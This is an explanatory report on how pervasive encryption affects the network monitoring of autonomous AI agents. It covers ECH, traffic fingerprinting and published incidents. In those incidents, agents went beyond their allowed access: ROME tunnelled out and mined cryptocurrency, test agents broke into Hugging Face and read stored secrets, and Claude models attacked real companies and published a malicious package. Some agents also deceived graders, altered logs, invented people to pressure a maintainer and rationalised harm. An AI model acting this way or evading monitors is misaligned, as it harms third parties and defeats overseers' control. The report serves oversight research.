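# Pervasive encryption and the monitoring of autonomous AI agents on networks

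## What does encryption hide when an AI agent uses a network, and what stays visible?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, and reads the results. The agent program and the model usually run on different machines, so an agent at work keeps producing network traffic. Companies, carriers and investigators have long watched traffic for signs of malware and misuse, but encryption now stops them from reading most of it. Encryption hides the payload, which is the content of each message, but leaves the metadata visible: addresses, packet sizes, direction and timing. Traffic analysis means inferring activity from this metadata without decrypting anything.

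*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of agents that employees run without approval, defines an agent as any software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out. This definition can cover a script of a few dozen lines as well as well-known products, but it excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

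A rogue agent takes actions that its operator did not authorise. A misused agent does harm because a person directs it to. The line is easy to draw on paper and hard to see on a wire. Suppose an agent tries to break out of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs code. If its user asked for that, the agent is misused. If it tried this unprompted in the middle of a harmless job, it is rogue, and the packets could look the same. Prompt injection blurs the line further: an attacker plants instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them. The operator authorised nothing of the kind, yet a person did direct the harm, so both names fit. What tells these cases apart is the instruction, and the instruction is payload. (An agent that an employee runs without permission may be neither rogue nor misused, only unknown to the IT department.)

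### One question, followed through the network

TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting a connection between a program and a server, starts with a short negotiation. The program's first message, the ClientHello, is unencrypted. It normally includes the server's name, because a machine at one address often hosts many sites and needs the name to select the right certificate. The two sides then agree on keys. The current version, TLS 1.3, encrypts most of the rest of the negotiation, including the server's certificate, and all the data that follows. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a 2026 internet standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls the server name perhaps the most sensitive item that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted.

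Encryption also does little to hide the size and timing of traffic. Moriarty and Morton (2018) point out in *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* that encrypted content is effectively as long as the original and that its timing barely changes. Programs can make traffic analysis harder by padding their packets or mixing several streams in one connection.

Each turn of an agent's loop therefore leaves a visible trace in its network traffic. For *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded network traffic and activity logs at the same time while agents worked through 20 kinds of task. *ANT* opens with an example in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answers a question using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of the study's question-answering runs consisted of a web search, a page fetch, a second search and a written answer. If Claude Code followed the same steps,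 someone watching the traffic along its path would see roughly the following.

The program first looks up the model provider's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. It then opens a TLS connection and sends the question along with its standing instructions. TLS hides the question and the reply, but the observer still learns that this machine contacted this provider, when it did so, and how many bytes went each way.

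The reply calls for a web search. Claude Code hands the search over to the model's backend, so no connection to a search engine appears. The observer sees only another burst of traffic on the connection to the provider, with the search terms encrypted inside it.

Fetching a page is different because the agent's own machine does it. The machine makes a new DNS lookup, opens a new connection and downloads the page. An observer can read the site's domain and IP address and estimate the size of the download. TLS hides the rest of the web address and the text, so the observer may know that the agent opened an online encyclopaedia without knowing which article. The program then passes what it found to the model, so an upload to the provider follows the download. Like the first search, the second search and the final answer stay inside the provider connection.

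When an agent reads a local file or edits code, no packets leave the machine until the agent sends the result in its next model call. Even so, agents can generate a lot of traffic. Li and colleagues collected 1,014 general question-answering runs, which produced 88,814 flows, a flow being the packets exchanged over one connection between two machines. Each run averaged about 88 flows and 16 megabytes.

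How much metadata can reveal therefore depends on where the work happens. In one of the misuse runs, an agent explored a deliberately vulnerable practice shop, listed its programming interfaces and attacked its database. Those steps send repeated requests from the agent's machine to the target, in a pattern that is visible even when the requests are unreadable. Writing attack code on request happens almost entirely in the exchange with the model, where it resembles ordinary programming, and Li and colleagues found that existing detection methods often miss it.

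### Hiding the name of the destination

In that walk-through, the observer learned the destination's name from both the DNS lookup and the ClientHello. Engineers have built a separate fix for each leak.

Encrypted DNS sends the lookup over HTTPS, plain TLS, or the newer encrypted transport protocol QUIC. This hides the name from anyone between the machine and the resolver, the server that answers the query, but the resolver can still read it. Used alone, encrypted DNS hides little from an observer on the path, because the same name appears in the ClientHello a moment later.

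Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) deals with that second leak. The company that hosts a site publishes a public key in the DNS. The program encrypts its real ClientHello with that key and places it inside an outer ClientHello that carries an innocuous name. The host decrypts the inner message and completes the connection with the right site. If decryption fails, the program can get a new key and try again. An observer can tell which hosting company the program contacted, but not which of its sites.

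How well ECH hides a destination depends on how many other domains share its outer name. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, a 2026 measurement study by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, found more than a million domains sharing a single outer name at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web. It also found independent set-ups in which the outer name was the site's own, so ECH hid nothing. The destination's IP address stays visible in every case, so a model provider that uses its own addresses would remain recognisable, whereas one behind a shared delivery network could be indistinguishable from the network's other customers. An unencrypted DNS query also reveals the name that ECH was meant to protect.

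The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published ECH as a Proposed Standard in March 2026 after eight years of development, but it is not yet widely used. Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found that 8.2% offered ECH in February 2025, 99.99% of them through Cloudflare. Using Mozilla's own measurements, Mansfeld and Inden (2026) reported in *A Browser's Perspective* that Firefox negotiated real ECH in about 0.3% of TLS handshakes in July 2026. Many other handshakes carry a dummy version, which browsers send so that a filter cannot block real ECH without breaking ordinary traffic.

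Hajda and colleagues report that about one in five Firefox clients uses ECH on a given day. The share of handshakes that use ECH can be much lower, because a client counts toward the daily total after one successful handshake and a browser makes many. Partial use of ECH also leaks information. Among 150,778 domains, they found 5,207 cases in which the main domain used ECH but a subdomain needed by the same page did not.

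All of these client figures describe browsers. An agent that runs as a command-line program gets ECH only if its encryption library supports it and the program turns it on. OpenSSL, which most web servers and much other software use, added ECH support only in version 4.0, according to Feisty Duck's *ECH Is Done but Can We Make It Work*. So for now, an observer on the path can usually still read the name of the server an agent contacts.

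### How encryption became the default

The push for wider encryption came from the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013, and none of it was designed with AI agents in mind. IETF members debated the programmes that November, and in May 2014 *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published as RFC 7258, recorded the organisation's consensus. It defines pervasive monitoring as widespread, often covert surveillance through the intrusive gathering of content or metadata, and lists timing and packet-size measurement among the methods. Its indiscriminate and very large scale sets it apart from other surveillance.

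Farrell and Tschofenig's argument about motive also applies to the search for rogue agents. They argue that designers should disregard the reason for monitoring, because an intelligence service, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same technique, and a protocol cannot block only those with bad motives. By that logic, a carrier that collected everyone's metadata without their consent to find harmful agents would be an attacker for protocols to resist. But Farrell and Tschofenig accept that some monitoring is beneficial, such as for network management and spam filtering, and they write that "making networks unmanageable" to defeat surveillance "is not an acceptable outcome". They expected a balance between manageability and protection from surveillance to emerge from real cases.

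Four years later Moriarty and Morton described how encryption affected network operators in RFC 8404. Carriers could no longer easily tell one application from another when a customer complained of choppy video, or store copies of popular content near its users. Companies that scanned outgoing traffic for leaked documents, or incoming traffic for malware, could no longer inspect it unless they decrypted it at a gateway. A few carriers responded by sabotaging the negotiation that switches on encryption between mail servers, so that messages were sent in plain text.

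Moriarty and Morton judge, however, that wider encryption has little effect on the detection of attackers, because malicious actors had strong encryption long before everyone else did. The operators of botnets, networks of hijacked computers, typically already encrypted their control connections, and incident responders had learned to find such traffic by its pattern. Moriarty and Morton also warn that a company that encrypts its whole internal network may lose some ability to detect intrusions. Both statements rest on operators' experience rather than on detection rates before and after encryption spread, so they are better evidence of where detection becomes harder than of how much harder it becomes.

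Encryption has since become close to universal on the web. *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service. In the third quarter of 2026, 95.10% of web requests on Cloudflare's network used HTTPS. The share was 98.86% for requests from people and 88.26% for automated requests, up from 84.09% a year earlier. Published figures differ because they count different things. Mansfeld and Inden report that about 89% of page loads in desktop Firefox use HTTPS, and another 6% go unencrypted to machines on the local network. Browser makers are still trying to reduce the remaining unencrypted traffic. Google (2025) announced that Chrome would ask permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting with the version due in October 2026.

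The figure for automated traffic is the most relevant here, but it combines AI crawlers with scrapers, monitoring programs and old scripts that nobody has updated for years, so it doesn't give a separate rate for agents. Nearly 12% of automated requests still cross the network unencrypted.

### Who can still read what an agent does

TLS protects a connection only as far as the server at its other end. When an agent calls a model, that server belongs to the model provider or an intermediary, and whoever runs it can read the conversation. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating parties can decrypt a message, so the service that carries it cannot read it. In email, TLS protects a message while it travels between servers, but each server can read it on arrival. If the sender also encrypts the text for the recipient, with a system such as PGP, the servers cannot read the text, although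 common email systems of this kind leave the headers unencrypted. An agent that reports to its controller through an end-to-end encrypted messenger hides the content from the messaging company, but the machines at both ends still hold the plain text.

How encryption affects monitoring therefore depends on the vantage point, the place from which someone observes the agent. The table assumes that connections use ordinary TLS and that a provider runs the model.

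| Vantage point | What an observer there can read | What escapes the observer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own machine | Prompts, replies, commands and files before encryption; which program opened each connection | Machines without monitoring software; agents that run in someone else's cloud |
| The local network | Addresses, sizes and timing for each device; names of sites, unless encrypted DNS and ECH hide them | Payload; which program on the device is responsible; laptops that are elsewhere |
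| The carrier | Similar metadata for many customers at once | Payload; often the individual device, because many can share one public address |
| The model provider | Everything the program sends to the model, including tool results, and every reply | Actions that the program never reports back; work done with other providers' models |
| The destination service | The requests it receives, in full, with their source address and any account used | The agent's instructions; what the agent does elsewhere; often, whether the visitor is an agent at all |

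Two of these rows can change. An organisation can read payload on its local network through TLS inspection, which decrypts and re-encrypts connections at the organisation's own gateway. Confidential inference, which runs a model inside protected hardware, can hide the conversation from the model provider.

The provider's row also depends on the route that the agent takes to its model. Canale and Soulis list several routes besides the direct one. An aggregator resells many companies' models through one service, so an observer on the path sees a connection to the aggregator whichever model the agent uses. A relay can offer a provider's service under an arbitrary and innocent-looking domain name. In most agent programs, the user can change the route with a single setting. A user can also run a model with downloadable weights on the same machine as the agent. Then no outside provider holds a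 record of the conversation, the model calls produce no external traffic, and an observer on the network sees only the connections that the agent's tools open.

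## What has exposed misbehaving agents so far?

Alibaba, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have published accounts of agents that took unauthorised actions on real networks, most of them in 2026. Network metadata exposed some of these agents, security logs exposed others, and a few were discovered only when the developer reviewed its own records months later. No account reports a detection made by decrypting traffic in transit, though decryption might have led to earlier detection in some cases.

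### Encrypted channels that raised an alarm

A team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for agents, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some alerts concerned attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

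The staff first suspected a badly configured outbound rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training system's records and found that the strange traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They could see in the model's logs that the agent had started the steps that produced the traffic. It had opened an encrypted tunnel over SSH, a remote-login protocol, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and had diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and its tasks required neither, so ROME was a rogue agent in the sense used here.

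Reading the encrypted traffic would probably not have exposed ROME sooner. An observer can notice probes of the internal network and mining-like traffic patterns without reading any payload. TLS inspection would not have decrypted the SSH tunnel, because SSH is a separate protocol. Reading the tunnel's contents would have shown what the agent sent out, which matters for judging the damage. But the staff did not know at first who or what was behind the traffic, and they learned this from the agent's own logs. *Let It Flow* gives no dates, so the time between the first misbehaviour and the first alert is unknown.

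Encryption also drew attention in a second case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

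The misbehaviour had started on 25 July, up to three days earlier. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

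In the worst sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. So at least one person at the destination had become suspicious during the run. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for suspicious files.

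Tor hid the content and final destination of the data, but its use stood out on a test machine. The agent's ordinary encrypted connections to GitHub raised no alarm, because AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and a connection to GitHub looks much the same whether the agent is fetching a program or posting a malicious one. TLS inspection at AISI's gateway could in principle have exposed the content of these connections and revealed the invented people before 28 July.

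But AISI already had that text in its transcript of each run, which records what the model wrote, the tools it called and the results that came back. Decrypting the connections would have given its staff a second copy of a record that nobody was reading during the runs. AISI writes that its general monitoring caught the traffic afterwards, and that monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier.

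### OpenAI's three alerts and the break-in at Hugging Face

The longest and best-documented case involves agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work without direct internet access, but they reached the internet anyway, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

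According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents through an internal server for software packages around 26 May 2026. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access. This was well before any security alert and more than six weeks before the break-in.

The first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for open services on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop, perhaps because a port sweep is less alarming in a test of hacking skill than elsewhere.

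The agents' heavy use of the package server crashed it late on 4 July, and a second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account with lasting access and other signs that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

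The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained internal data from one of the company's production machines, and that afternoon the agents gained the ability to run commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters.

Hugging Face found the intrusion without any help from OpenAI. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company dates its detection to earlier that week, so roughly two to five days after the first data left. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security telemetry, meaning the logs and alerts from its own machines, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. Staff then had AI agents work through a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, which let them reconstruct the timeline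 in hours where they would normally have needed days. (The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands, so they used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own hardware.)

Hugging Face could tell from these logs that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. The next day, 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the incident had affected its data.

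OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after its monitoring tool detected unusual calls linked to the package server. The calls were to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. They came from newer activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure and were not part of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

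The two investigations connected on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to replace credentials they had found among files the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day, ten days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face machine and more than three weeks after the port sweep alert.

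Readable traffic would hardly have helped on 27 June or 5 July, because the delay came from how people judged what they had found. The monitoring had worked, the responders had found the right evaluation, and the agents' notes were readable on a server that OpenAI controlled.

Decrypting traffic might have helped more from 8 to 11 July, when the agents were sending requests to outside services, some containing other people's credentials. A gateway that decrypted and scanned those requests might have recognised the credentials. Metadata might have been enough, however, because test workloads that should have had no route to the internet were causing connections to unfamiliar sites. OpenAI's later chronology dates many individual actions to the minute, so much of the evidence must have survived in records that investigators could read. In one instance an agent encrypted a private archive before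 uploading it, so anyone who opened the TLS connection would still have been unable to read the file.

Decrypting traffic in transit would have helped Hugging Face even less, because its own servers receive the requests in plain text. The company needed a way to pick out the few related events and enough staff to respond at a weekend. It says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

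OpenAI thinks it missed a chance to catch the misbehavior earlier in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It estimates that its current system for monitoring this text would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI made it in retrospect about its own system, which it had expanded after studying this incident. But the estimate has some support, because OpenAI reports that the models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they planned to deceive the automated graders. Some models tried to erase or alter their message logs, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs available to its graders and monitors. The developer doesn't need to decrypt the chain of thought, because its own system produces it.

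### Incidents that turned up in old transcripts

Anthropic found the next set of incidents by searching its past cyber evaluations; nobody had received an alert about them. It began the search on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, to look for signs that its Claude models had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By 24 July the search had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

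All three incidents happened in test environments run by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it.

In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. A third model, still in internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it concluded the company was real.

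PyPI's own security systems made the fastest detection, removing the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. The detection did not reveal that an agent had written the package, and Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own review in July. Of the three companies whose systems Claude entered, Anthropic had reached two by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

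In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called the account troubling and pointed out that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. A fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, went undetected for about seven months. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed the set containing this incident, which also involved internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

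Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Decrypted traffic would probably have added little. The machines were supposed to be offline, so any connection to the public internet was already a warning, and an observer could have seen it from the metadata. A scan of 9,000 targets is also easy to notice. Anthropic writes that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it concedes that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on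 only a sample of transcripts.

A complete transcript can also mislead its reader. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 remarked that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same habit when they recreated AISI's test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its human targets were part of the exercise, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that trusts the reasoning may miss an attack that the model has described as harmless, whether it reads the transcript directly or obtains the text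 by decrypting network traffic.

Most of these incidents come from hacking tests, but some recorded misbehaviour happened elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took in evaluations and while working for Anthropic's staff. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. US federal, state and local agencies run some of the websites involved. Anthropic judges the real-world impact minimal and considers these actions much less serious than the break-ins.

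On the network, a form submission over HTTPS looks like an ordinary visit to a website. The site's operator can read every field but may have no reason to suspect that an agent filled in the form. Only the transcript shows that Claude should not have sent it.

### A misuse case from the provider's side

The agents discussed so far were all rogue, but in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case of deliberate misuse, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic reported that it found the operation by monitoring accounts on its own service.

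A carrier between the attackers and Anthropic would have seen encrypted connections much like those of other Claude Code customers. Decrypting them would have given the carrier the conversations Anthropic already held, but probably not the account records that link those conversations to each other.

The public evidence for the espionage case is thinner than for the others, because it rests mainly on the word of Anthropic, which also sells the product involved. In the Hugging Face incident, two companies started from opposite sides and identified the same storage account and the same stolen credentials. A Thoughtworks analysis, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, discusses why parts of the security community were sceptical of Anthropic's claims.

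### The cases compared

The table lists the two halves of the OpenAI incident separately because different people detected them with different evidence. It leaves out the website cases from October, which Anthropic described in less detail to protect the organisations concerned.

| Case | Who noticed, and from which vantage point | Signal | Time until detection | Would decrypting network traffic have helped? |
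|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME at Alibaba | Training staff, through a network firewall and then the agent's logs | Policy violations and mining-like traffic from training servers | No dates published | Unlikely: the logs identified the agent |
| OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, on its own network and servers | Notes between agents, a port sweep, an outage, unusual identity-related calls | First sighting around 26 May; runs stopped from 19 July | Perhaps between 8 and 11 July; not at the earlier alerts |
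| The same agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, as the destination service | A combination of signals in security logs | Roughly two to five days | No: requests reach its servers in readable form |
| Claude in Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Anthropic, in stored transcripts | Signs of internet access and of attacks on real systems | About three months for the April case, seven for the January case | No: any internet connection was already a warning |
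| The malicious package from one of those runs | PyPI, as the destination service | Automated security checks | About an hour | No: PyPI had the package itself |
| AISI's hacking test | AISI, on its local network | Data leaving through Tor | Up to three days | Possibly, but the transcripts held the same text |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Anthropic, as the model provider | Suspicious account activity | Unclear | No: the provider could already read the conversations |

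The slowest detections took three and seven months, even though the developer had full, readable transcripts of everything the agent did. The two quickest detections with known dates came from an automated check at the destination and an alert about an encrypted channel. A complete record helps investigators explain an incident, but it does not speed up detection if nobody examines it until something else prompts them to.

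### The agents that nobody caught

These are only the cases that someone detected and chose to publish, and their number depends heavily on who has looked. Anthropic's four incidents would probably still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own, and even then the first search missed one of them. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

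The sample is also skewed, because in most cases a developer or evaluator ran the agent and kept a full log. Decrypting the network traffic looks redundant when a readable copy already exists. But a criminal who runs a downloaded model on private hardware controls any log and has no reason to share it, so investigators would have to rely on network traffic and whatever the victims recorded. Encryption could hinder investigators most in such cases, which are also the least likely to appear in public incident reports.

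The closest thing to such a case is Hugging Face's position between 13 and 19 July, when it had only its own records and did not know who was attacking. It still detected the intrusion, removed the attackers' access and reconstructed what they had done, with TLS in use as normal. It could not identify the model or the operator until OpenAI called. However, Hugging Face is a well-equipped technology company, not a typical victim. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and the attacks on them used basic techniques.

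The agents may be unrepresentative too. Most were taking hacking tests with their usual safeguards switched off, and several faced tasks that were impossible or wrongly set up. OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Someone directing an agent to do harm would have more reason to avoid port sweeps, mining and a sudden burst of Tor traffic, which are all fairly easy to detect.

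For these reasons, the incidents cannot provide an estimate of recall, the share of malicious cases that a detector flags. Only a handful of cases have been published, and nobody knows how many malicious cases there were in total.

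## How much of an agent's behaviour can be inferred from encrypted traffic?

The published incidents give no estimate of recall, but controlled experiments can. Researchers run agents on chosen tasks, record the encrypted traffic, and test how much a program can infer about the task from the recording. In the results so far, programs can often identify the model or agent product and infer something about the kind of work, but they can only sometimes tell whether the work is harmful.

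### From a packet recording to a label

Inference from encrypted traffic starts with a trace of its packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) represents a trace of n packets as $F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$, where $t_i$ is the time of packet i since the start of the trace, $s_i$ is its size and $d_i$ is its direction. This representation excludes IP addresses and anything else that could identify the two endpoints. For example, if someone asks a chatbot a short question, the trace might start with 400 bytes going out at 0.00 seconds, followed by 120 bytes coming in at 0.60 seconds, 118 at 0.63 and 125 at 0.66.

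The next step is to turn this list into features, numbers that summarise the trace. Pouryousef and colleagues compute 176 of them, including packet counts, average gaps and the sizes of bursts. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction, so the three incoming packets in the example form one burst of 363 bytes that lasts 0.06 seconds.

A classifier then learns which features go with which label. Researchers train it on many labelled traces, then test it on traces it has not seen. Some classifiers use hand-picked features, while many neural networks learn their own from the sequence of packets. Both kinds need labelled traces, which are usually collected by running the same services as the people under observation. The classifier can only assign labels that appear in its training data. In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to one of those labels. An open-world test adds traces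 that belong to none of them, which the classifier has to flag as such.

When the label is a known website, model, agent or task, this is called fingerprinting. It began with websites. Each page loads its own set of text, images and scripts, so its encrypted download has a characteristic pattern of sizes. In 2002, Andrew Hintz described how to identify sites from these patterns. Much of the later research tried to identify pages that people visited over Tor. Early methods used features chosen by hand. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) instead trained a neural network on only the order of incoming and outgoing packets, and researchers now apply the same network to AI agents.

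### The leak in streamed replies

Chatbots introduced a new leak in encrypted traffic. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. Encryption barely changes the length of a message, so if each token is sent separately, packet sizes reveal the number of characters in each one.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) found this leak in services from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. The lengths alone don't determine the words. In the paper's example, a sentence says that someone has one thing and another, but a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun are missing. There are nearly 800,000 grammatical ways to complete it. To narrow the choice, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into text. They gave it the previous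 sentence as context and sample replies from the target chatbot, which had a predictable style and repeated stock phrases. In the published version of the study, this method reconstructed 27% of replies accurately and recovered the topic of 53%.

That result is now mostly of historical interest, since several services have started to pad their messages or send tokens in groups. But an observer may be able to identify a conversation's topic without recovering its words. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether classifiers could tell from packet sizes and timing if a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to most of the 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise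 new wordings.

The score measures how high precision, the share of flagged cases that are on target, stays as recall rises. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and guessing would get about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Sending tokens in groups did not reliably lower the score. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent more than four at a time, and the score for them was still about 99%.

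Two features of the design inflate these numbers. Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, far more than on any real network. The comparison questions were chosen at random, and few of them can have been about financial crime. A classifier might therefore do well on this test by recognising the general shape of a cautious legal answer, even if it couldn't tell money laundering from tax advice. The recordings also predate the fixes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI made after McDonald and Bar Or warned them.

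### Recognising the agent and the user's occupation

An agent's encrypted traffic can reveal more than a chatbot's because the agent pauses to wait for tools and returns images and files as well as text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) show the resulting traffic patterns in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. When an agent draws a picture, it sends a short description and pauses, and then a large burst of data follows. When an agent makes a diagram, it writes out a layout, passes it to an outside service in a single call and goes quiet for a while. A text-only exchange produces a fairly even stream.

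Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint, a system that tries to recognise individual agents from patterns in their encrypted traffic. They collected 7,311 traffic traces from 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They cut each trace into 1,800 equal slices of time, counted the packets and bytes going each way in every slice, and trained a neural network on the counts. AgentPrint's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and falls if either is low, was 0.866 for naming which of the 50 agents was in use. Random guessing would score about 0.02. When the test included agents from outside the 50, the score was still 0.848.

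The classifier scored lower, at 0.824 and 0.812, when it was given only the connection to OpenAI. The difference came largely from traffic to other sites, which a browser contacts when a user follows a link in the agent's reply. AgentPrint could also sort traffic into five kinds of activity, such as image generation, document analysis and calls to outside services. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.924 for this task in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix. Plain text was the hardest to classify, both by agent and by activity, and general-purpose agents that only wrote an answer were often confused with one another.

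The final step is to infer a person's occupation from the agents they use. Someone who uses a coding agent and a debugging agent every day is probably a programmer, and Zhang and colleagues used this idea to score each of 12 groups of occupations. For simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% across all 923 occupations in their database. For 49 real people it was 69.1%, against 25% for guessing at random. The evidence from real people is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues started from these people's preferences among agents instead of following their traffic over weeks or months. They simulated the mistakes that fingerprinting would make by shuffling some of the preferences. Still, they have good reason to treat the whole method as a threat to privacy.

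AgentPrint has a more basic limit as a way to find harmful agents. The 50 agents ran on OpenAI's servers, so the traffic was mostly between the user and the service, and any tool use was hidden from an observer. The prompts were also written to bring out each agent's speciality, and Zhang and colleagues left out agents without special capabilities. Under these conditions, an observer can use a fingerprint to identify which product someone is using, but a person who misuses an agent will usually be using the same product as thousands of others.

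### Recognising the model and the task

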